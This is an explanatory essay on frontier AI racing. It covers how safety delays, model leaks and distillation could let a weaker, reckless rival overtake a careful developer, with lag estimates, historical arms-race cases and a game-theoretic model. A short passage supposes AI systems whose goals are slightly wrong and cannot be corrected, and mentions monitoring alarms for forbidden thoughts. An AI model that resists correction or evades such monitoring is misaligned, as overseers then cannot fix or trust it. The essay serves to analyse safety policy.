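# When careful AI developers race against weaker, reckless rivals

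## A careful developer, a reckless rival and a leak

A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, compete to build the world's most capable AI systems. The best models at a given time make up the frontier. Before releasing a new system or training it further, a company may stop to make it safe by checking that it does what its makers intend and that outsiders cannot easily use it to cause serious harm. Companies differ in how much of this work they do.

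A careful developer is a company or state project that will delay or limit a system to make it safe. A reckless rival is a competitor that would build or deploy the same system without those precautions. These are roles, and more than one real company claims to be the careful developer.

Suppose the careful developer is well ahead and the rival is too slow to catch up on its own, but then the careful developer's work leaks. A leak here means any transfer of a developer's capabilities to others that is against its interest or beyond its control. The rival might use an idea from a published paper, or train its own model on the stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. In the most extreme case, someone steals the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and can then run the model and alter it. (Some developers publish their weights on purpose, and these models are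 called open-weight.) A big enough leak can put the rival ahead, because it doesn't spend time on safety work. The careful developer must then speed up, secure what it still has, or reach an agreement.

### Why safety work takes time

None of this would matter if making AI safe took no extra time. In *Aligning adds time* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, argued that it does take longer. The essay compares two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%, while the other cuts every corner. Yudkowsky claims that the careful project will ordinarily need at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. If a system takes a year to build recklessly, that means at least six extra months. The two-year cap applies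 only when the reckless project takes more than four years.

The reasons are mostly ordinary engineering ones. A safe system needs extra parts, such as monitoring tools or a second AI that inspects the first. Tests run longer, and more people have to approve each change. If a human must approve every major action, the system can move only as fast as that person does. Because nobody knows beforehand which part will fail, the team has to over-build all of them. The Space Shuttle's engineers, for example, could not put their extra effort into the O-rings alone. Yudkowsky also points to NASA, which got nearly bug-free code on some projects at about a hundred times the usual cost per line.

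These analogies make a delay very plausible but give little indication of how long it would be. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, gives a more concrete picture in *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, a list he wrote in July 2017 and that was published later. He imagines a team that could have its system improving itself within a year if it were reckless. In one example, the team wants alarms that go off when the system thinks about something forbidden, but nobody can read its "thoughts" well enough to build them. In another, the system's goals are slightly wrong and the design offers no way to correct them. Each discovery means months of redesign or retraining. Soares warns that the list is narrow, and he expects the actual problems to come earlier and be worse.

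OpenAI delayed some of its work for safety reasons in 2026. In July, its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model for long-running tasks that had failed during internal use in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests. In August, the company stopped reinforcement learning (training by rewarded trial and error) on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested safeguards, according to a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI also slowed development of a model called Astra because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities.

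A two-week pause is much shorter than six months, so these episodes do not confirm Yudkowsky's figure. They do support a point on Soares's list, that a developer can find out what safety work it needs only after it has something to test. That makes the length of the delay hard to know in advance. Pacing means deliberately slowing capability progress, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, describes it as labs giving themselves "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety bar, rather than as a fixed delay. A higher bar therefore requires more time. Racing, the opposite policy, means developing as fast as possible, at the expense of safety where the two conflict.

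### The condition

Let C be the number of months the careful developer needs to build the system, and S the further months it needs to make the system safe. S is its safety time. Let R be the number of months the rival needs on its own, skipping the safety work. The rival is too weak to win if

R > C + S.

Subtracting C from both sides gives R − C > S, which is perhaps easier to think about. R − C is the careful developer's lead on the day its system first works, meaning the time its rival still needs to match that system. The careful developer can finish its safety work before the rival catches up if this lead is longer than S, the time that work takes. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, calls using the lead this way "burning a lead" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. The developer slows down alone and stays ahead, but only for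 as long as its lead lasts.

If the finished model leaks at month C and the rival can use it d months later, the rival is ready at month C + d. The careful developer is ready at month C + S, so the rival is first whenever d < S.

That condition no longer includes R. Once they hold the weights, a rival that was five years behind is in the same position as one that was one year behind, except for whatever their weakness adds to d.

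Suppose, for illustration, that C = 12, S = 9, R = 30 and d = 2. Without a leak, the careful developer has a safe system at month 21, nine months before the rival has an unsafe one at month 30. With the leak, the rival is ready at month 14, seven months before the careful developer. To catch up just by working faster, the careful developer would have to do nine months of safety work in two.

The outcome also depends on when the leak happens. If someone steals the model at month 15, the rival is ready at month 17 and still wins. A theft at month 19 produces a tie, and any later theft leaves the rival behind. The window in which a theft makes the developer lose is therefore S − d months long, or seven months in this example. Each month of added safety work lengthens that window by a month, so a more careful developer has to guard its finished model for longer.

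### Two cases that look similar

In a race between equals, where R = 12 in the example, both sides could build the system in a year. A side that skips safety would then beat one that doesn't by nine months, even without a leak. People often describe the United States and China as being in such a race, but Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

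Equals may be able to avoid a race that a careful developer facing a reckless rival cannot. In a simple model from Carlsmith, two countries could each rush to build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if neither rushes. You therefore have reason to rush if the other country will, but if it is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, which many players would not accept for any prize. In this situation, which game theorists call a stag hunt, restraint can hold without enforcement as long as each side expects it of the other. But a reckless rival may well not believe in the danger, and Carlsmith notes that restraint breaks down if even one player doesn't, because that player will rush whatever the others do.

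The other case is a careful developer that is behind because its rival skipped safety from the start. If R = 18, the rival is still the weaker developer, taking six months longer to build the same system, but it finishes three months before the careful developer does in month 21. This happens whenever R lies between C and C + S. The rival stole nothing, so better security would not have kept the careful developer ahead. The careful developer has to build faster, find a quicker route to safety, or get the rival to stop.

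The difference matters when judging a developer's claim that leaks have forced it to hurry. The claim assumes both that the rival would have lost without the leak (R > C + S) and that it can win with it (d < S). Evidence of theft bears only on the second assumption. If the rival would have won anyway, the theft only changed when it would win.

### Where the worry comes from

In *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, slides for a 2017 conference at Asilomar, California, the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that more openness in AI research narrows the gap between the leading developer and its nearest follower. He suggests a gap of perhaps a couple of years with little openness, a few months with a lot, and none with complete openness. He then supposes that safety requires significant extra work after the AI is complete. If that work takes longer than a few months,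 a leader in an open field cannot do it and stay ahead.

MIRI's strategy summary from the same year accordingly called for a trustworthy project with a lead large enough to spend substantial time on safety, and with the secrecy to protect it. Rob Bensinger of MIRI quotes the summary in a comment under Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022). The introduction to Soares's list puts the time for safety at more than a year.

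The best-known statement about weak rivals is in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022). AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. *AGI Ruin* argues that the spread of computer chips and the steady publication of better algorithms lower the cost of building AGI every year, so "increasingly weak actors", with a shrinking share of the world's computing power, become able to build a system that could destroy the world. Yudkowsky guesses that five more actors will have that ability two years after the first does. If all the strong actors refrain, a weaker one will still build such a system later, unless progress in both hardware and software stops everywhere. Yudkowsky also argues that the leader can't prevent this by building something weak and harmless, because a less careful developer will catch up, perhaps six months later, and build the dangerous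 version.

In the symbols above, Yudkowsky's argument is that R keeps falling for everyone, even if nothing is stolen. This is slower than a leak and harder to stop. Yudkowsky asserts the figures of two years and six months without deriving them, but his general conclusion needs much less support than those numbers do. If the cost of building a given system keeps dropping, some reckless developer will eventually be able to afford it.

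Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described the sudden version in *Lock down the labs* (2024), part of the essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the scenario that worried him most, China or another adversary steals the weights of a model that can do AI research by itself, just before such models start to greatly speed up progress. The thief, which may have been "way behind", puts the model to work at once, skips the precautions and erases the American lead. The careful side then has to race as well, so it loses the time it had for safety. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to two years gives a reasonable margin to get safety right, while one to two months gives none.

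By 2026 this reasoning had reached company policy. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* reported that in February Anthropic walked back an earlier pledge to pause under certain conditions, arguing that the world is less safe if one lab stops while its rivals race. This argument assumes that a rival is close enough to take the lead, even without a leak.

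### What the condition assumes

It assumes, first, that S is large. The most promising way to shrink S is to have AI systems do the safety research, which they may do much faster than people. Carlsmith puts great weight on this, but adds that the amount of time still matters when AIs do most of the work. Developers can also do part of the safety work while they build, so S includes only the months of work that remain.

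A bigger assumption behind "winning" is that being first settles the outcome. In the example without a leak, the careful developer has a safe system at month 21, but the rival's unsafe one still arrives at month 30. The nine-month lead is worth having only if the careful developer can use it to prevent the unsafe system or withstand its effects. Yudkowsky accepts this and concludes that the leader must use its system for some act drastic enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. Others expect that the first country to build advanced AI would gain global dominance, which would also settle the outcome, though in a worse way. Rendall and colleagues also report the opposite view, that spies might make any such advantage short-lived.

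Two months is a reasonable guess for d only if the leak gives the rival most of what it needs. A leak of methods alone would shorten R without replacing it. Even stolen weights may not be enough. Aschenbrenner thought that GPT-4's weights, without the recipe behind them, would do little for China, and expected theft to matter only once models became far more powerful. The rival also needs chips to run what it has stolen and people who can work with it. If d were ten months instead of two, the rival in the example would be ready at month 22 and would lose by a month.

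## Finding out how far behind the rival is

Checking whether R > C + S requires an estimate of R, the number of months the rival needs on its own. Outsiders can see only the models that the rival has released, so estimates start there. You choose a measure of capability, take the rival's best score today, find out when the leader first scored that high, and count the months since. Any such measure misses quite a lot, so you then correct the result for what it leaves out.

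### One lag, worked out by hand

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, maintains an index suited to measuring the gap between rivals, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It combines each model's results on many benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, into one number. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) explains the method, which comes from exam statistics. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope (how sharply results rise as capability rises). Epoch fits all these numbers together to best predict the models' actual scores. A model can therefore have an ECI score without being tested on every benchmark.

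Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on April 20, 2026, scores 151.6 in Epoch's data. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores slightly lower, at 150.0. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on November 18, 2025, scores 153.5. The leaders therefore passed Kimi K2.6's level in mid-November, so it was five months behind when it was released.

By May 28 nobody had released a better open-weight model, and the lag had grown to more than six months. A lag measured this way grows by one day every day and drops when the follower releases a better model, so measuring it on release day gives the smallest number. Epoch avoids this by averaging the daily lag from January 1 to May 28, 2026.

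The scores are uncertain. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3 and its range for Gemini 3 Pro from 150.8 to 161.4, so Gemini 3 Pro, the older model, may not be the better one. Epoch therefore recalculated all the scores many times on resampled data. It counted an open-weight model as level with an older frontier model if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. By this rule, open-weight models were four months behind on average. The average lag was six months if the open-weight model's best estimate had to be higher than the older model's.

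The 5% rule settles most doubtful cases in the rival's favor. It is therefore sensible for a developer that wants to know how little time it might have, but a poor basis for arguing that the rival is close enough to justify racing.

### The measurements so far

Epoch AI used a similar method to compare countries, treating two models as equal if their scores were within one point. From 2023 to about the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The gap was largest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

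Two governments also test Chinese models themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives results for two Chinese models. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, and named the older American models that GLM-5.2 matched (CAISI, 2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the institute's other estimates, including one for cyber capabilities and one from a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

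| Date | Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, general, average since 2023 | 7 (range 4–14) |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models and the frontier, general, average since 2023 | 3 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, general, average since January 2026 | 4 (6 under the stricter rule) |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, general | 6 |
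| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber | 4–7 |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3, general | 4.4–5.3 |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, furniture assembly | about 7 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6–7 |

The open-weight rows and the Chinese rows measure nearly the same thing, since almost all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the frontier American ones are closed. The table is not a reliable guide to the trend, because its rows use different tests and different rules for what counts as catching up. Within AISI's own testing, the cyber gap shrank from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. However, AISI warned that this did not show whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026. Epoch's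 figure of 6–7 months in October fits that warning, though it comes from different tests.

Ahmed (2026) gives the newest figure in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warning on November 27 that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect. That gap would be larger than any measured in 2026 but within the range since 2023. If a careful developer had to plan with one number for the best Chinese models, six months would be better than four.

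Some reports give the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. To convert a percentage into time, you need to know how fast the leader's score is rising. In late May, the best open-weight model on Epoch's index scored only 5% below the best closed one (151.6 against 159.4), but it was four to six months behind.

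The nearest rival may be another American frontier company rather than a Chinese one. Between November 2025 and March 2026, the top score in Epoch's data went from Google to OpenAI, back to Google, and then to OpenAI again, by margins smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. A developer that considers such a rival reckless leads it by a few weeks at most, and may have no lead.

### What the scores leave out

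Anyone can read the questions in a public benchmark, so the questions and answers end up in training data, by accident or otherwise, and developers can adjust a model until its score goes up. Both are hard when the testers keep the questions private. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more for the public ones. The real lag is therefore probably longer than four months.

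Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on July 16, 2026, shows how much the choice of test matters. On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, it beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then seven weeks old, on 30 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then one week old, on 19. But scaling01 points out that 24 of those benchmarks tested vision or work as an agent, while none tested cyber skills or very long documents. Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind on an index weighted towards coding and agent tasks, and about five months behind on a preliminary ECI score. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch mostly keeps private, it still scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model.

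(Private tests can also make the gap look too big. To protect their questions, testers often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, and a badly configured server makes a model look weaker than it is.)

Unreleased models are a bigger problem. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. During those weeks, anyone measuring Anthropic's position from outside would have put it too low. Followers hold models back too. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights while it finished safety work, as Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. (That is also a reason not to assume that whoever is behind must be reckless.) The correction is simple if you know the delays:

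true lag = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay.

If the public lag is five months, and the leader holds its models for two months before release while the follower holds its own for half a month, the true lag is six and a half months. A developer knows its own delay exactly but has to guess its rival's. Outsiders have to guess both, so they can't easily check a developer's claim that its rival is close.

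All the lags in the table measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. But a developer deciding how much safety work it has time for needs to know how long the rival will take to reach the leader's current level. The two are equal only if both sides improve at the same rate. A developer that gains 25 ECI points a year covers an eight-point gap in under four months, while one that gains 14 points a year needs almost seven.

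scaling01 estimated both for Kimi K3. Looking backward, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Looking forward, Moonshot and Z.ai would each match Mythos Preview almost nine months after its announcement, with a plausible range of roughly 6.6 to 12.5 months. The forward number is the one that corresponds to R − C, and it is larger here because Mythos Preview was a big jump and the Chinese companies' scores were rising more slowly than Anthropic's. It is also a forecast from fitted trend lines, so it could easily be wrong. A follower might speed up, since copying is easier than inventing, and a leak would make the whole extrapolation useless.

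Scores also don't measure how many copies of a model each side can run. A country with fewer advanced chips may match a rival's model and still get much less work out of its own. But the follower's models can be very cheap. DeepSeek V4-Pro came out five months after Claude Opus 4.5 and had similar skills on short cyber tasks. On tasks that both models solved reliably, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and estimated a cost of $0.28 for V4-Pro.

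### From months to capability

How much is four months worth? METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. A follower that is L months behind would then manage tasks shorter by a factor of

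2^(L / 3.6).

METR's longest horizon for a public model is 27 hours. A follower four months behind would have a horizon about 2.2 times shorter, or around 12 hours, and one seven months behind would have a horizon about 3.8 times shorter, or around seven hours. The same lag in months is a bigger difference in capability when progress is faster. If horizons doubled only every seven months, a follower four months behind would have a horizon just 1.5 times shorter.

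This calculation mixes two measures, though. The four months come from Epoch's index of many benchmarks, and the 3.6 months come from METR's tasks. The formula compares the frontier today with the frontier four months ago, so it gives the follower's time horizon only if the follower is also four months behind on long tasks. Some evidence suggests it is further behind. On AISI's short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like frontier models from four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI calls this weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations, and it can't tell whether the models got stuck because they lacked hacking skill or because they couldn't sustain such a long task.

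You also can't tell from a ratio of task lengths whether the follower is dangerous. GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind on cyber capabilities, but Epoch's researchers found that it could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

### Racing a rival that is not there

So far the errors have been a few months either way. A much worse mistake is to race a rival that isn't close, or has stopped racing. Governments have done this with weapons, and *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) draws on two of the best-known cases.

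In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable, because chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission months before, Germany had excellent physicists, and almost nobody outside the country knew what they were doing. Roosevelt approved a bomb program in October 1941. At its peak, the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of American GDP.

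In 1942, as the Manhattan Project was getting going, the German leadership decided against an all-out effort to build an atomic bomb. It did so because its experts expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and because weapons factories needed the workers and materials. A small German group kept working on a reactor but never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Americans achieved one in Chicago in December 1942. Most of the Manhattan Project, which was started for fear of a German bomb, therefore took place after Germany had decided not to pursue one in earnest.

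The Allies learned only in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, when an American intelligence mission captured German physicists' papers in Strasbourg that November. Around the same time Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, heard from a British colleague that there was no German bomb to deter. He was the only scientist to leave the project for that reason, and he had to keep the reason from his colleagues. Work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the first test took place in July. Einstein later told *Newsweek* that had he known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb", a remark quoted in an earlier version of the article by Emery-Xu and colleagues. Without the German threat, the United States would probably have built the bomb later, though how much later is guesswork.

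The missile gap began in 1957. That August the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force expected the Soviets to have hundreds of ICBMs, perhaps as early as 1959, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Army and Navy intelligence disagreed, but their objections had little effect.

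Khrushchev was bluffing. The Soviet Union had decided in 1958 not to build up its ICBM force, and satellite photographs revealed this in 1961. Daniel Ellsberg, then a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, later wrote that the Soviets had four ICBMs against about forty American ones. The official US estimate of September 1961 was higher, at 10 to 25 launchers, but by either count the missile gap favored the United States.

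Emery-Xu and colleagues connect the mistake to the American build-up to more than 1,000 ICBMs by 1965. This is only partly convincing, because the United States had only about forty when it learned the truth and built nearly all the rest afterwards. The false belief seems to have started programs that then had their own budgets, factories and supporters. The Manhattan Project similarly continued after November 1944. So a developer that speeds up because of a rival should decide beforehand what evidence would make it slow down again and who will keep looking for it, because few people will want to find that evidence once everyone is working at full speed.

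Secrecy and incentives made both mistakes harder to correct. Few people could see the evidence, and most of those who could were working on the race. A weak rival may want to look strong, as Khrushchev did, and a leader may want its rival to look strong because that brings in money and weakens the case for restrictions. In August 2026, Abdullahi reported Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.3 rivals the top American models in coding and cybersecurity. The claim suited both Z.ai and any American company that wanted to argue against slowing down, but Epoch's tests put the model six to seven months behind on cyber capabilities.

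Governments have also underestimated their rivals. After 1945, American officials expected the Soviet Union to need about a decade to build a bomb, but it took four years, with help from spies. Because estimates have been wrong in both directions, it's worth spending a lot to find out how far behind a rival is. For AI, that means looking beyond released models, which show roughly where a rival is but not whether it's trying to win. Large chip purchases, new data centers, government spending and leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing would be better signs of a sprint.

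### When it helps to know

You might expect that better information about rivals always makes a race safer. The model from Emery-Xu and colleagues shows why it doesn't.

Two states compete to build a powerful technology. Each has a research capability x and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety costs speed, so a state's performance in the race is k = x − s. The first state wins with probability

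e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)).

Here m is the decisiveness of the race. When m is zero, the race is a coin toss, and when m is very large, the slightest advantage decides it. The winner then uses the technology, which goes well with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hits both states equally. A state's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If its rival wins safely, it gets 1 minus the enmity, a number up to 1 that measures how bad the state considers that outcome.

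The effect of information is easy to see in an extreme case where the better performer always wins and enmity is 1, meaning each state thinks a safe win by its rival is as bad as a disaster. If each state knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of half that capability, according to the paper's formula. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead in capability, up to a maximum of 1, and the laggard does no safety work.

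For example, a leader with a capability of 1.4 chooses a safety level of 0.7 while capabilities are secret, which leaves a 30% chance of disaster. If everyone learns that its rival's capability is 0.2, the lead is 1.2, so the leader can choose full safety and stay ahead, and the risk falls to zero. But if everyone learns that the rival's capability is 1.3, the lead is only 0.1, so the leader cuts its safety level to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%.

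So public information helps when the rivals are far apart and does harm when they are close. Whether it makes the race safer on average depends on how decisive the race is. If luck matters a lot, cutting corners adds little to a state's chance of winning, so even close rivals don't cut many, and public information makes the race safer. In a decisive race it can make the race more dangerous, as an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues had found for high enmity. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, public information starts to do more harm than good at m = 6. The states are never worse off if they don't know their own capability either, because a state that doesn't know whether it is ahead or behind has little reason to gamble.

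In one extension of the model, some states mind a disaster less than others do. A careful state, which minds a lot, still lowers its own safety level when it faces a reckless rival that doesn't. In another extension, the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. Both sides then invest less in safety, since each gets less of the benefit of its own caution.

The historical evidence for the model is thin. Emery-Xu and colleagues offer four cases, one for each combination of a small or large gap with secret or public capabilities. The missile gap is their case of a large, secret gap that led to a dangerous race. The space race after Sputnik is their case of a small gap that became public and had the same effect. But they picked cases that fit, and the missile gap doesn't fit very well. States in the model are uncertain about each other but not systematically wrong, whereas the US Air Force was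 badly wrong in one direction. Later events fit even less well. In October 1961 the US government publicly let the Soviets know that it had seen through their bluff. A laggard in the model would then have become more cautious, but the following year Khrushchev shipped shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly, many historians think, to make up for the ICBMs he lacked.

The article's policy advice leaned towards the view that AI is not a decisive race. It warned against hype about rapid progress and cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. That advice has held up poorly. If a company can predict fairly well how much its next model will improve with more spending on computing power, small advantages matter more. When two developers are a few weeks apart, publishing their exact positions could then do real damage.

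For a careful developer whose rival is six months or more behind, the model implies nearly the reverse. The developer should want the gap to be common knowledge, because a rival that knows it can't win has less to gain from cutting corners. The developer also has to be sure the gap will last, because the model assumes each side's capability is fixed for the whole race, which rules out the rival catching up by stealing the leader's work.

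## How leaks let a weak rival win or do harm

In the running example, the rival needs 30 months on its own. The careful developer needs 21 months, 12 to build the system and 9 to make it safe. Stealing the finished model would put the rival ahead, but most leaks are smaller. They save the rival part of its remaining work, which may or may not be enough for it to win.

### How big a leak has to be

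Suppose a leak in month t saves the rival a fraction f of the time it still needs. The rival then finishes in month

t + (1 − f)(30 − t).

In month 6 the rival has 24 months of work left, and the careful developer is due to finish in month 21, nine months ahead of it. A leak that halves the rival's remaining time lets it finish in month 18, three months before the careful developer. A leak that saves only a quarter lets it finish in month 24, three months too late. To win, the rival needs a leak that saves it more than the nine months by which it was going to lose. A later leak has to save a larger share of the remaining time, because nine months is three-eighths of what the rival has left in month 6 but half of what it has left in month 12.

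Small leaks add up, though. If a second leak in month 12 also saves the rival a quarter of what is left, the rival finishes in month 21 and ties. A third leak would put it ahead. Repeated leaks matter because papers and model outputs reach rivals steadily.

The formula also assumes that the leak helps with whatever is slowing the rival down. If the rival is waiting for a data center, a better training method may save it much less time than the method took to invent.

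### Published ideas and departing staff

A published idea is the easiest thing to copy. In 2017 Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. The law professors Arbel and Tokson recount in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) how OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google.

Competitors can learn a lot from a product even if its maker keeps the method secret. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model (one that works through a problem in writing before it answers), but said little about how it had built it. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson think competitors learned the most important thing, that the approach worked at scale, just from o1's release. They could then stop hedging and put their people on it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives a similar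 example from biology. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

Those months went into the details that a published idea leaves out. The follower has to work out which details matter and then train a model, which might take another three months while the leader keeps advancing. MiniMax and Z.ai, two of the Chinese companies that follow the frontier, still spend far more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. They could skip most of those experiments if they could learn what to do from the public record.

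Stronger developers also copy ideas from weaker ones. Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" to reverse-engineer DeepSeek's techniques after R1. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying ideas can make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power, which is roughly what many Chinese companies face. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

Employees who move to a competitor bring knowledge that published papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based, does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. A researcher can therefore legally take years of experience to a rival, as long as they don't take the company's files.

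This probably does more to keep the American companies level with each other than to help a weak rival abroad. According to Epoch AI, junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. A developer should therefore take this channel much more seriously if the reckless competitor it worries about is in the same city than if it is in China.

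### Distillation

A company that distills a rival's model sends it large numbers of tasks, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation becomes a leak when a competitor does it without permission.

The most detailed accusations come from Anthropic, which does not sell access to its Claude models in China. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on February 23, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The three had over 16 million exchanges with Claude, mostly aimed at reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. Anthropic caught MiniMax while its campaign was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the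 model's release.

Anthropic's later counts of exchanges are much higher. It next accused Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and described campaigns by seven Chinese companies.

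| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | – | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
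| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure | – |

(The seventh company, SenseTime, bought some of its transcripts from data vendors, and Anthropic gives no count for it.)

These numbers don't show a growth rate, since the periods differ. They are also one company's account of its competitors. Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence, using account data, network records and in some cases confirmation from other companies, but outsiders can't check most of this evidence. In its February statement, Anthropic also uses the campaigns to argue for export controls, which it already supported.

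DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. The dispute resumed in July, when the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers objected that the charge lacked evidence.

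China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations baseless and a double standard, and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that by September 30 OpenAI had reached a conclusion and accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

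That same month, three American security agencies made a stronger claim than any company had. In a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six companies and called distillation the "core" of their development strategy. But the advisory gets dates wrong. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in January 2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August, and Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until September. Such errors are a reason not to rely on the word "core", though they don't show that the campaigns never happened.

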